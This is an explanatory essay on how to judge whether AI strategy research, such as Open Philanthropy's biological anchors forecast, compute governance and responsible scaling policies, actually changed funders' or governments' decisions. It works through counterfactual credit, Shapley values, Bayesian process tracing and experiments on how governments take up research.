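# The Record of AI Strategy Research That Changed Real Decisions

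## What AI strategy research is and what its record is used to show

AI strategy research is research on what funders, companies and governments should do about advanced AI. It differs from technical work on the systems themselves, such as finding a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests. A strategy researcher asks who should require such a safeguard and what should happen if a company cannot supply it. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) defined the field as the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI, including its political, economic, military and ethical sides. Flynn was then managing the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research group that has since closed.

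A standard question in the field is how soon we will have transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The answer matters to funders. Clarke pointed out in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022) that slowly growing a large field of experts looks less promising if such AI is near. If it is very far off, work on governing it should probably have a lower priority.

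Researchers hope to reach funders, AI companies and governments, which can do quite different things. The most important funder here is Open Philanthropy, a large backer of AI safety work that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its own researchers wrote reports that informed its grants, according to *AI strategy careers*, a guide from about 2022 by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI decide what to train, what to release and with which safeguards. Governments have the most options, and AI Impacts' *Framing AI strategy* (2023) lists regulation, the nationalisation of companies, and state research projects modelled on the Manhattan Project. A government decision also tends to involve many more people than a grant does, which makes the effect of any one report harder to see.

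Much of the research concerns compute, the computing power that developers use to build or run AI. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it took. Forecasters and lawmakers like this measure because training compute correlates with what a model can do. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Google described this relationship in detail in 2022.

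### Broad and narrow research

Macrostrategy is the broadest kind of strategy research. It is the study of which problems and long-run outcomes matter most, and it is usually several steps removed from any particular decision. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) reports that the institute's founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, prefers to describe macrostrategy as the study of how long-term outcomes for humanity may depend on what people do now. The subject need not be AI. A current example, from Forethought's *Our research* page, is whether a first mover could lock everyone else out of outer space.

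Applied analysis is narrow research on a question that an identifiable decision-maker faces, such as which chips to control or what a safety policy should contain. GovAI, a research centre that began inside the Future of Humanity Institute and left it in 2021, gives an example in its *Annual Report 2025*: which AI capabilities do experts believe would genuinely heighten biological risks? A company needs some answer before it can say when its models require extra protection. GovAI also reports a growing number of requests for advice from AI companies drafting safety policies and government bodies drafting public policy.

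Some authors use "strategy" more narrowly. In Clarke's scheme, strategy research only picks high-level goals, such as weakening the incentive for AI developers to race one another. Tactics research then looks for a plan that would serve the goal, such as a mechanism for sharing the profits of advanced AI. Policy developers turn the plan into a precise request, advocates press it on a government or a company, and civil servants or company staff carry it out. Information also flows back to researchers, who choose different questions when they know what is politically feasible. The broader meaning suits the dispute about influence better, because the field's defenders cite successes from several of these stages.

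A narrow question is not always applied. How much computation the human brain performs is a fairly narrow question that no minister or chief executive needs to settle, but Clarke counts it as strategy research because answering it helps to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

### The claim of a track record

In the field's early years, its advocates hoped for influence but did not yet claim to have had it. Flynn held that, apart from a few robust recommendations, concrete policy work had to wait until researchers knew which direction to push in. Nobody yet knew whether a national AI laboratory was a good idea or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents, and a bad law is hard to reverse. Five years later, a commenter on Clarke's overview doubted that any idea in AI governance had gone all the way from strategy to implementation.

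BlueDot Impact's guide, from about the same time, was more positive. It listed four successes since 2015, including Open Philanthropy's work on when transformative AI might arrive and research on the semiconductor supply chain by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. The guide called the list a guess, qualified three of the four entries with "arguably", and acknowledged that several successes over a handful of years "isn't much".

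By 2026 the claim had become firmer. In its guide *Macrostrategy research* (2026), 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, opens its case for entering the field by stating that it "has a track record of influence". It gives three examples of problems that people now take seriously but would probably not be thinking about if researchers had not gone looking for neglected problems: the moral status of AI systems, the interests of future generations, and the welfare of wild animals. 80,000 Hours adds that macrostrategy helped to widen the range of AI risks that people work on, from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) to engineered pandemics and the gradual loss of human power.

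These are claims about attention, and none of the three examples includes a budget, a rule or a product decision that the research changed. The claims may well be true, and a field that finds an important problem early has done something useful.

80,000 Hours acknowledges several difficulties with macrostrategy research. Researchers theorise about AI systems and political situations that do not exist yet and have little historical precedent, so they often cannot check their conclusions against reality. Their topics are abstract and do not always suggest a policy. They will probably spend less time in policy circles than AI governance researchers do, and have less say over the technology than safety researchers inside the large companies. 80,000 Hours replies that they can still have influence indirectly, through grantmakers and non-profit founders whose priorities eventually reach the people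 in charge. This is plausible, but it makes claims of influence harder to test, because other causes can affect the outcome at each extra step.

### The argument from past success

A career adviser cites the record as a reason to take up the work, and a funder could cite it as a reason to pay for more. Spelled out, the reasoning needs five premises:

1. Certain decisions by funders, companies or governments changed.
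2. AI strategy research caused them to change.
3. The change was good.
4. The known cases are typical of the research as a whole.
5. Further research would do as well as past research.

If all five hold, more AI strategy research is a good use of money and talent. The argument can fail at any of them, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. For example, a historian might prove that a report caused a law, but the law might still be a bad one.

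Showing that a decision changed is harder than it looks, because a decision can be smaller than its announcement and can later be revised. GovAI noted in March 2026 that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, had just undergone its most significant update yet. Anyone who counts the adoption of that policy as a success has to ask what the company is committed to now. Whether research caused the change is a separate question with its own tests. A change can also be harmful. 80,000 Hours itself cites the overpopulation scare that followed Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, when several governments did harm in response to a vivid forecast.

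The fourth premise is hard to support because people who compile lists of successes go looking for them, so their examples may not be typical. Sandberg, a long-serving member of the Future of Humanity Institute, warns at the start of a history of the institute that the account "will not be unbiased, nor complete". A defender could drop the claim that the successes are typical and argue, as an investor in start-ups might, that one very large success makes up for many failures. That argument is reasonable but no easier to support, because it requires estimates of how many projects came to nothing, how many did damage, and how large the successes were.

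Even a representative record would have to carry over to the future. In support of this fifth premise, BlueDot Impact cites one expert's estimate that multi-person organisations together employed fewer than 20 people full-time on big-picture AI strategy, and infers that many of the easier discoveries may remain. The inference is weak because a small field may also have found its best ideas first. AI could also take over the research itself. *Which questions can’t we punt?* offers an "eyeballed guess" that capacity for strategic research will be a hundred times greater than today in about five years, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15. On that view, the important questions for people now concern the early, mostly human part of the transition, and past success with remote questions is a poor guide to the value of more such work today. 80,000 Hours thinks it unwise to count on macrostrategy being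 automated soon, given how unevenly AI abilities develop.

### What "influence" can mean

Much of the disagreement about the record comes from a loose use of the word "influence". It covers at least five outcomes:

- People read the research.
- People cite it.
- It changes what somebody believes.
- It changes what somebody decides.
- It changes what happens in the world.

Scholars who study the use of research have made similar distinctions for decades. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) adapted Knott and Wildavsky's 1980 scale and applied it to survey data on 1,129 Canadian social scientists. The scale has six stages: researchers pass their results on to practitioners, who then read and understand them, cite them, try to adopt them, let them influence a choice, and finally apply them. The main barrier was at the first stage, between researchers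 who passed nothing on and those who did.

The ladder is a useful reminder that most research stops short of a decision, but it does not exactly fit the question here. Landry and colleagues treat the rungs as cumulative, so that influence builds on citation, but an official may act on an idea picked up in conversation and never cite anything, or cite a report to support a choice made months before. The top rung is application, which does not show whether applying the research did any good. The evidence also came from the researchers themselves, who were asked to judge statements such as "My research results influenced the choice and decision of practitioners". Accounts of influence in AI strategy often have the same weakness, because they come from the people who did the work or from their colleagues and funders.

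Even a legal duty to use research does not show that anyone used it. Since 2003, Dutch law has required every municipality to write a health policy memorandum based on epidemiological research. De Goede, Putters and colleagues (2010) nevertheless wrote in *Knowledge in process?* that it was largely unknown whether and how the research entered local policy.

The work of Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, illustrates the differences between the five outcomes. His book *The Precipice* (2020) introduced a wide audience to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. According to 80,000 Hours, the office of the UN Secretary-General then invited Ord to advise it, and he contributed to a major UN report that called for AI regulation, new international institutions to govern existential risks, and a laboratory to monitor long-term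 issues. So the book had readers, and it very probably affected what some people in that office believed. But this doesn't establish that anyone decided to regulate AI as a result, or that the risks became smaller.

Three other cases have a stronger claim to have influenced decisions, and the argument from past success relies mainly on them. The biological anchors forecast, produced by Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy in 2020, estimates when transformative AI will arrive by comparing the compute needed to train it with quantities from biology. It may have changed how Open Philanthropy spent its money. Compute governance means steering AI development through the chips and computing power it needs, and its defenders connect it with US export controls on AI chips and with compute thresholds in law. In a responsible scaling policy, a developer states which AI capabilities would require which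 protections and what it will do if those protections are not ready. These policies started as a proposal and spread to several companies, then into legislation.

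## How to judge whether research changed a decision

Each of the three main cases rests on a claim about what a funder, government or company would have decided without the research. Counterfactual influence is the difference between that decision and the one they actually made, including any difference in timing. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the general form as the value of the world with a contributor minus the value of the world without that contributor.

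The estimated influence of research on a decision depends on what one imagines removing. Suppose a report persuaded a minister. Without the report, its authors might have made the same case in conversation. Without the authors, a rival group might have published something similar a year later. Removing the whole field of AI strategy research would probably make a larger difference. Anyone claiming influence therefore has to say what they are removing, and a funder deciding whether to renew one group's grant should not use the estimate for the whole field.

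### Likelier, earlier or different

Take an invented rule on AI developers. Without a certain research project, the rule has a 60% chance of passing. With the project the chance is 70%, and where the rule was coming anyway, it arrives six months sooner. The early version runs for five years to a fixed end date, so the late version would have run for four and a half. The research then earns:

0.1 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 rule-years

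Of this, 0.5 rule-years come from the extra chance that the rule exists and 0.3 from the earlier start. Crediting the research with the whole rule, or 5 rule-years, would overstate its effect more than sixfold.

The fixed end date matters because if the rule ran for five years from whenever it began, an earlier start would add no rule-years. The research would then get credit for 0.5 plus the value of having the same protection sooner, which could be large for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

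The sum also gives the expected credit before anyone voted. Once the rule has passed, that credit rises a little, because the research did not end in failure. If the research never turned anyone against the rule, then 60 of every 70 rules that pass with its help would have passed without it. The chance that this rule passed because of the research is therefore one in seven, or about 14%. A historian who finds both the report and the rule may easily guess a much higher number.

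Research can also change the content of a decision that was coming anyway, so each version needs a weight for its value. Suppose a year of the rule that would have passed without the research is worth only 80% as much as a year of the actual rule. The expected value without the research is then 0.6 × 4.5 × 0.8 = 2.16, the expected value with it is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, and the gain rises from 0.8 to 1.34. If the research instead made the rule worse, and a year of the version it displaced would have been worth 25% more than a year of the actual one, the gain is only about 0.13, even though the research made the rule more likely to pass and brought it forward. Most disputes about AI policy concern content, so this part of the calculation deserves more attention than it usually gets.

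### When there is more than one cause

A decision is overdetermined when it had several causes, any one of which would have been enough. Sempere's example is the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz each worked it out at roughly the same time, and if one of them hadn't, the other still would have. Neither man therefore gets any counterfactual credit, although calculus is worth a great deal. The chip controls might be overdetermined too, if officials who were worried about China's armed forces would have restricted AI chips whatever the think tanks published.

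A funder could reasonably pay for two reports and later find that one was redundant. Suppose two groups each write a report with an independent 60% chance of persuading a minister. The chance that at least one succeeds is 84%, so each report adds 24 percentage points to the chance of success with the other alone. In 36% of cases both reports would succeed, and removing either one would not have changed the decision.

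When several contributions are each necessary, their counterfactual credits instead add up to too much. Sempere imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, who each give $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. The project needs both donations, so each donor gets counterfactual credit for all 15 units. The credits sum to 30, twice the good produced. Similarly, a researcher who designs a rule and an official who steers it through a ministry can both truthfully say that it would not exist without them. A reader who adds up the claims in several organisations' annual reports may count the same rule several times.

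### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a way to divide credit among contributors. Each contributor's share is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. Sempere lists the properties that determine the formula: the shares sum to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, the actual order of arrival makes no difference, and a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing.

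Suppose a research group and a campaign group together win a rule worth 10 units. Alone, the campaigners would have won a weak version worth 4, and the researchers would have achieved nothing. If the researchers join first, they add 0 and the campaigners then add 10. If the campaigners join first, they add 4 and the researchers then add 6. Averaged over the two orders, the researchers add 3 and the campaigners add 7, which sums to 10. Their counterfactual credits, 6 and 10, sum to 16.

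| Situation | Counterfactual credit (researchers, campaigners) | Shapley credit (researchers, campaigners) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule needs both groups | 10, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Either group would be enough | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| The campaigners alone would win a version worth 4 | 6, 10 | 3, 7 |

The table also shows why a funder should be careful with Shapley credit. Each group gets 5 units whether the rule needs both groups or either one would be enough. But if the funder stops paying the researchers, the rule is lost in the first case and survives intact in the second. The Shapley value doesn't measure what this grant would change, which is what the funder needs to know.

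*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* nonetheless calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value where people cooperate. The underlying worry is fair, since people who each claim the full counterfactual credit will overrate their own work and may choose badly. In Sempere's example, Alice and Bob could have backed separate $1,000 projects worth 10 units each, for a total of 20. Each instead prefers a joint project worth 15 units, because each can claim credit for all 15, and the world ends up 5 units worse off.

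But Alice and Bob can avoid this mistake without a credit formula if they choose together and compare 15 with 20. Shapley credit can also mislead a funder. A research group that joins a campaign already certain to win can receive 5 units of credit despite adding nothing, which makes it look better than a separate project worth 4. Sempere offers an informal proof that people who each maximise Shapley value per dollar also maximise the total, but the proof does not seem to hold when work is redundant in this way.

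An organization's share of the credit also depends on how the other contributors are counted. In another of Sempere's invented examples, an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders raises the figure to 35%. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If ten government bodies were all necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000 and its cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20, even though the same number of people were vaccinated. Similarly, the White House, a commerce department and a legislature can be counted as one contributor or three, and a think tank's share of the credit for an AI rule will depend on that choice.

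Shapley values are therefore best for dividing credit for a success, or for stopping two funders from each claiming all of it. For deciding what to fund next, an honest estimate of the difference the money would make is more useful, provided it accounts for what other people would do.

### Process tracing and Bayes' rule

These calculations all require an estimate of whether the research mattered. Nobody can rerun history without the report, so the estimate has to come from evidence about a single case. The usual method is process tracing, in which an investigator compares how likely each piece of evidence would be if the research had changed the decision with how likely it would be if it had not.

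Bayes' rule turns those two likelihoods into a new probability. Let the claim be that the decision would have come later, taken a different form or not come at all without the report. Say the investigator starts by giving this a 30% chance. Then an insider names the report as the basis for the decision. The investigator thinks this testimony 50% likely if the report mattered and 10% likely if it did not. The calculation is:

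(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.22 = 68%

Now suppose that the only evidence is a citation of the report in the decision document. Officials cite a lot of things. A citation might be 90% likely if the report mattered and 70% likely if it did not, which gives:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 = 36%

The citation hardly changes the estimate, even though it was very likely if the report mattered. How much evidence changes the estimate depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, which is 5 for the insider and about 1.3 for the citation. The following table adds other evidence, again with invented likelihoods.

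| Evidence | Likelihood if the report mattered | Likelihood if it did not | Chance that it mattered, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule copies an unusual number from the report | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| An insider names the report as the basis | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| An insider with a motive to praise the report does so | 50% | 30% | 42% |
| The decision document cites the report | 90% | 70% | 36% |
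| The decision document does not cite it | 10% | 30% | 12.5% |
| A near-final draft of the decision is older than the report | 5% | 30% | 7% |

On these figures, a citation is only weak evidence that research changed a decision, but a missing citation counts seriously against that claim. This is common with evidence that one would expect to see if a claim were true.

Investigators can multiply the Bayes factors of several pieces of evidence, but only if the pieces are independent both when the claim is assumed true and when it is assumed false. Two insiders who separately name the report would raise the 30% to 91%. If the second insider is repeating a story that the first told at a conference, the figure should stay near 68%. This matters in a small field, where many people can repeat the same account of a success.

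An obvious objection is that somebody has to make up the likelihoods. Methodologists have argued about this for some years, and Fairfield and Charman are prominent among those who favour using Bayes factors for qualitative evidence. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) treats it as the main point of contention, and proposes calculating a range of Bayes factors under stated assumptions, then checking whether the evidence still favours the hypothesis under the most demanding ones. Anyone can do a simple version of this check, which won't settle a disagreement but will show which assumption is in dispute. If a sceptic thinks the insider's testimony was 30% likely even if the report did nothing, the result is 42%, which no longer supports the conclusion that the report probably mattered.

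### What evidence to look for

An investigator should first check the order of events, because a report cannot cause a decision already made. The publication date is often the wrong date to use, since researchers circulate drafts and brief officials in private, sometimes months before publication, and officials may settle a matter long before they announce it. The investigator should instead try to establish when the decision-makers first encountered the idea and when they committed to a decision. Dated drafts, meeting records and budgets are more useful for this than the final text. Even if the research came first, that is weak evidence of influence, because many reports come out before any given decision.

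Distinctive wording or numbers can be much stronger evidence of influence. Coincidence is a less likely explanation when a law uses the same unusual FLOP threshold as an earlier paper than when both say that "powerful" AI systems should be covered. The paper and the law might still share a source, such as an official who suggested the number to both the researchers and the drafters. Even a copied number is mainly evidence that the research affected the content of the rule. The legislature may have wanted some threshold anyway, in which case the effect of the research is the difference between this threshold and the one the legislature would probably have chosen otherwise.

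Insiders know which papers people discussed and which arguments they found persuasive, but they may have reasons to misreport this. A politician may credit outside experts to make a political choice look technical, or deny outside influence to look independent. A funder likes to hear that its grants worked, and a former grantee who now works in government may be glad to say so. Testimony is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, for example when a researcher admits that the ministry had already made up its mind. The researchers in Landry and colleagues' survey judged their own influence and had no reason to understate it.

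Asking insiders "Did this report influence you?" prompts them to say yes. It is better to ask what persuaded them, wait to see whether they mention the report, and then ask which option they would have chosen without it. Insiders can be sincere about having relied on a report and still be wrong about that last question, because they might have made the same choice anyway.

The investigator should test rival explanations as carefully as the favoured one. This means writing down what else could have produced the decision, such as a military worry or a company's wish for good publicity, and asking what evidence each cause would have left behind. Where possible, the investigator should also compare cases. If another government faced the same events and made much the same decision without seeing the research, the research probably mattered less than it seemed to.

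### How officials use research

The likelihoods in these calculations depend on how people use research when making decisions. Scholars usually distinguish instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. In instrumental use, somebody acts on the findings to solve a particular problem. In conceptual use, the research changes how people understand an issue, without pointing to any one action. In symbolic use, people cite research to justify a position they hold for other reasons, or use ongoing research as an excuse for doing nothing.

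The sociologist Carol Weiss argued that conceptual use matters in a 1977 article, *Research for Policy's Sake*, calling it the "enlightenment function" of social research. Weiss wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Conaway, whose career has been spent connecting research and policy, thinks this is probably far more common than the instrumental use that people in education tend to assume.

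If Weiss was right, the usual search for evidence is biased. Instrumental use leaves memos, citations and copied numbers. But an official who has gradually come to think of computing power as something governments can regulate may not remember where the idea came from. A missing citation is therefore nearly as likely whether a claim of conceptual influence is true or false, and it would be a mistake to lower the estimate to 12.5% because of it. Symbolic use produces citations without influence, which is why the likelihood of a citation was as high as 70% in the example where the report had no effect.

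A report's defenders can't assume it had conceptual influence just because they find no instrumental influence. An idea that reached officials from many places probably had many authors, and removing any one of them may have changed little. Conceptual influence can still be detected when officials start to use a new category or ask different questions at hearings, and people who had contact with the research do so earlier than people who had none.

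### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book about the US federal government, the political scientist John Kingdon sought to explain why some ideas go unadopted for years and then succeed quickly. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the evidence included 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979, and the book dealt with how subjects reach the agenda, not with how politicians make the final decision.

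Kingdon's account, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, separates problems, policies and politics into three streams and describes a policy window as an often brief chance to join them. The problem stream contains conditions people want dealt with, the policy stream contains proposals, and the politics stream includes elections and shifts in the public mood. The streams run largely independently, so specialists may develop a solution well before anybody in power faces the problem.

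University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces Kingdon's description of the policy stream. Researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest-group analysts try out ideas on one another at lunches and hearings, in papers and in draft bills. Kingdon calls this mixture the "policy primeval soup". Some ideas combine, others fade, and a long process of "softening up" gets people used to the ones that survive. New ideas do appear, but Kingdon gives more weight to the recombination of old ones. According to Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, proposals last if they are technically feasible, fit decision-makers' values, have a reasonable cost and appeal to the public.

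When a policy window opens, there is rarely time to start the research. Kingdon, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, writes that successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Even so, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that many windows for major policy change open, but most close before anyone can exploit them.

Kingdon's account changes how to estimate what would have happened without the research. A sudden event, such as a famous AI product or a military scare, may have made a government act, in which case no report caused it to act. But officials in a hurry choose from the proposals at hand. If nobody else had a workable proposal, the window might have closed with nothing done, and the researchers who had one ready deserve a lot of credit. If five similar proposals were available, the winning one deserves credit only for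 how much better it was than the runner-up. An investigator should therefore look for other proposals circulating at the time, which a history of the winning idea is likely to leave out.

Getting an idea onto the agenda is also a separate step from getting it into law. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as successful only when a government selects one idea from among its competitors and formally adopts it. Researchers who helped put AI chips on the agenda had real influence, but on an earlier step than the rule.

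### Experiments on whether governments use research

*How Research Affects Policy* (2021) provides some direct evidence about how often research changes policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with Brazilian municipalities, in partnership with the municipalities' national confederation.

The smaller experiment tested whether officials wanted research and believed it. The 764 officials, mostly mayors, came from 579 municipalities. They first guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own area, and could then give up some of their lottery tickets to learn the result of a real trial. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36 and moved their estimates towards the result. They put more weight on larger trials, though less than a simple Bayesian calculation would justify, and about a quarter did not change their estimates.

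The larger experiment measured policy, using a sample of 1,818 municipalities whose mayors attended a convention in Brasília in 2016. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of the mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on research about taxpayer reminder letters, which trials had shown to be a cheap way of getting people to pay on time. The other 937 were not invited. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which group a municipality belonged to phoned its officials and asked whether it sent reminders. They reached somebody in 81% of municipalities.

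Attending the session raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7% in the control group. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. This is the effect on mayors who came because of the invitation. The average effect across everyone invited was roughly 4 points.

These figures illustrate why testimony is a poor guide to whether research changed a decision. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have used reminders at the control group's rate, then about 42% of them used reminders afterwards, and three quarters of those would have done so anyway. Yet even these mayors might have honestly told an interviewer that the session was the reason for the letters.

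Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the research findings may not fully explain why mayors adopted the policy. Some mayors may just have learned that reminder letters exist, and a bare recommendation from a trusted organisation might have had the same effect. The researchers also chose the policy partly because it was cheap, simple and uncontroversial, which made adoption more likely.

Results from the United States are less encouraging. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that tests small changes in how governments communicate. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter about unpaid bills. Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every city department involved whether it had kept using the new version. The departments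 had done so after 27% of the trials.

The strength of the evidence was only weakly related to whether cities adopted a treatment. They adopted 30% of the treatments with a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those with a negative estimated effect. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third to 38% in the top third, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adoption was much more closely related to whether the city already sent a letter or email of that kind. Cities adopted the treatment after 14 of the 21 trials (67%) that used an existing communication, and after 6 of the 52 (12%) that introduced a new one. Academics and behavioural specialists had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points between the two groups, but the actual gap was 55.

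DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. If a city already sends a letter, somebody has the job of sending it, and changing the words is easy. For a new letter, somebody has to find the staff and make it a priority, and the cities sent nothing after most trials of new communications. Each trial randomised who received which letter, but whether a trial involved an existing letter was not random, so some other difference could explain part of the gap. The gap persisted when the researchers compared trials within the same city and controlled for other trial features.

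### From reminder letters to AI policy

Both sets of results come from cheap, repeated decisions with little political opposition. A government imposes a particular set of chip controls once, and there is no control group of similar governments that never received the research. The controls cost billions of dollars, and companies and foreign states oppose them. The research also differs, because the mayors heard the results of trials, while AI strategy researchers mostly offer forecasts and arguments about things that have not happened yet. One cannot apply the 10 points from Brazil to an export control.

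The Brazilian experiment refutes the view that political leaders never act on what researchers tell them. Its result probably applies best to decisions that one person or a few people can make after a direct briefing, such as a grant or a company's internal policy. The mayors had considerable personal power over the decision, so they were more like foundation directors than officials in a large ministry.

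The American finding about existing letters suggests checking, in each AI case, whether the research proposed changing an existing procedure or creating a new one. Officials who already run an export licensing system can add a chip to a list, whereas a new licensing body for AI models needs a law, a budget and staff. If inertia affects the federal government as it does city governments, research should have more effect when it proposes changing an existing procedure. But officials are also more likely to make such changes without the research, so easy adoption does not prove that the research had a large counterfactual influence.

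The adoption rates also help set a starting probability. DellaVigna and colleagues cite comparable studies in which 24% of 41 innovations with US development funding reached more than a million people and 54% of 633 Chinese policy experiments became national policy. Adoption is easier to achieve than counterfactual influence, and most of these projects already had a willing partner. The American cities had cleared the political obstacles before their trials began and still kept only 27% of the new versions. By that standard, a starting probability of 30% is generous for a strategy report picked at random, though it may be too low for one a decision-maker requested.

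## Whether the biological anchors forecast changed its funder's decisions

Open Philanthropy asked for the biological anchors report, and a decision-maker who asks for a report is more likely than most to act on it. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes Open Philanthropy as probably the source of most of the money in AI safety. Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, and the draft runs to over 200 pages, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

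In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to share the key graphs widely because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". Most of the effort had gone into the structure of the model, and Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux".

### From a brain to a date

The model compares the computation required to train a transformative AI with the computation that somebody could afford to buy. Both amounts change every year, and transformative AI becomes feasible when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

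Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra estimated it by comparison with biology, as others had done before. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on the number of operations the brain performs per second. In 1988 he predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Cotra instead estimated the computation needed to train something like a brain, which is far more than the amount needed to run one.

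Cotra considered six hypotheses. Three of them assume a neural network about as demanding to run as a human brain, and differ only in horizon length, which is how long the network must work on a task before it gets useful feedback. A network that predicts the next word in a text gets feedback at once, while one that learns to run research projects might wait months. For these three hypotheses, roughly:

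training FLOP = FLOP per second of running × seconds per example × number of examples

If each example lasts a week instead of a minute, the same number of examples takes about 10,000 times as much computation.

The table gives Cotra's figures for all six hypotheses, as a participant quoted them in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an online debate from December 2025. The requirements fall over time because researchers find ways to train the same system with less computation, but Cotra assumed a limit to this decline.

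| Hypothesis | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP required in 2020 | Requirement halves every | Median by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while a person grows up | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 10^26 |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, very short tasks | 10^31 | 3 years | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 × 10^30 |
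| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, tasks of intermediate length | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, tasks of up to several years | 10^38 | 2 years | 10^34 |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 2 years | 10^36 |

The highest median estimate of the computation required is ten trillion times the lowest. The model can still produce a usable date because the amount of affordable computation grows exponentially. If that amount doubles every year, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about ten years.

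The affordable amount of computation is the money somebody will spend on one training run, multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys. Cotra expected training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. This example uses that figure, the medium-horizon hypothesis, and round numbers for the rest. It assumes that a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so the largest run uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If spending then doubles every two years and the price of computation halves every two and a half, the affordable amount grows by a factor of about 1.87 a year.

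The requirement starts at 3 × 10^34 and halves every two years until it reaches its limit of 3 × 10^31 in 2040. The affordable amount is then about 4.6 × 10^30, which is 6.5 times too small. It grows 1.87-fold a year, so it reaches the requirement three years later, in 2043. The run would cost around $500 billion, so the date also depends on someone being willing and able to pay for it.

The full model does this with probabilities. The medium-horizon requirement is a wide range with a median of 3 × 10^34, and the chance that the affordable amount has reached it rises each year. Cotra gave each hypothesis a weight and added up the weighted chances. The six weights sum to 90%. Epoch AI explains that the remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six requirements are much too low. The result was roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

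### The 2022 revision

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, reported considerably shorter timelines. According to a summary of the update, Cotra now put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The median was now ten years earlier, as indicated by the title of Stein-Perlman (2022), *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

The largest change was in what Cotra thought AI would have to do to be transformative. In 2020 Cotra had imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 automating most of the work of AI research seemed sufficient, because the resulting systems would speed up the development of better ones. If the field would otherwise need ten years to build an AI scientist, automated researchers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to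 one year. Writing code for AI research also seemed learnable from short tasks, so Cotra put more weight on the hypotheses that required less training compute. Progress since 2020 had also been surprisingly fast.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten found it suspicious that none of Cotra's roughly five changes to the forecast simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, the input that later proved most wrong. The reader suspected that the date in the 2020 forecast had been late because an earlier one would have sounded eccentric. The reply was that a closer look made this explanation less likely. It still can't be ruled out, because the model depends on so many judgement calls.

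### How the forecast looks in late 2026

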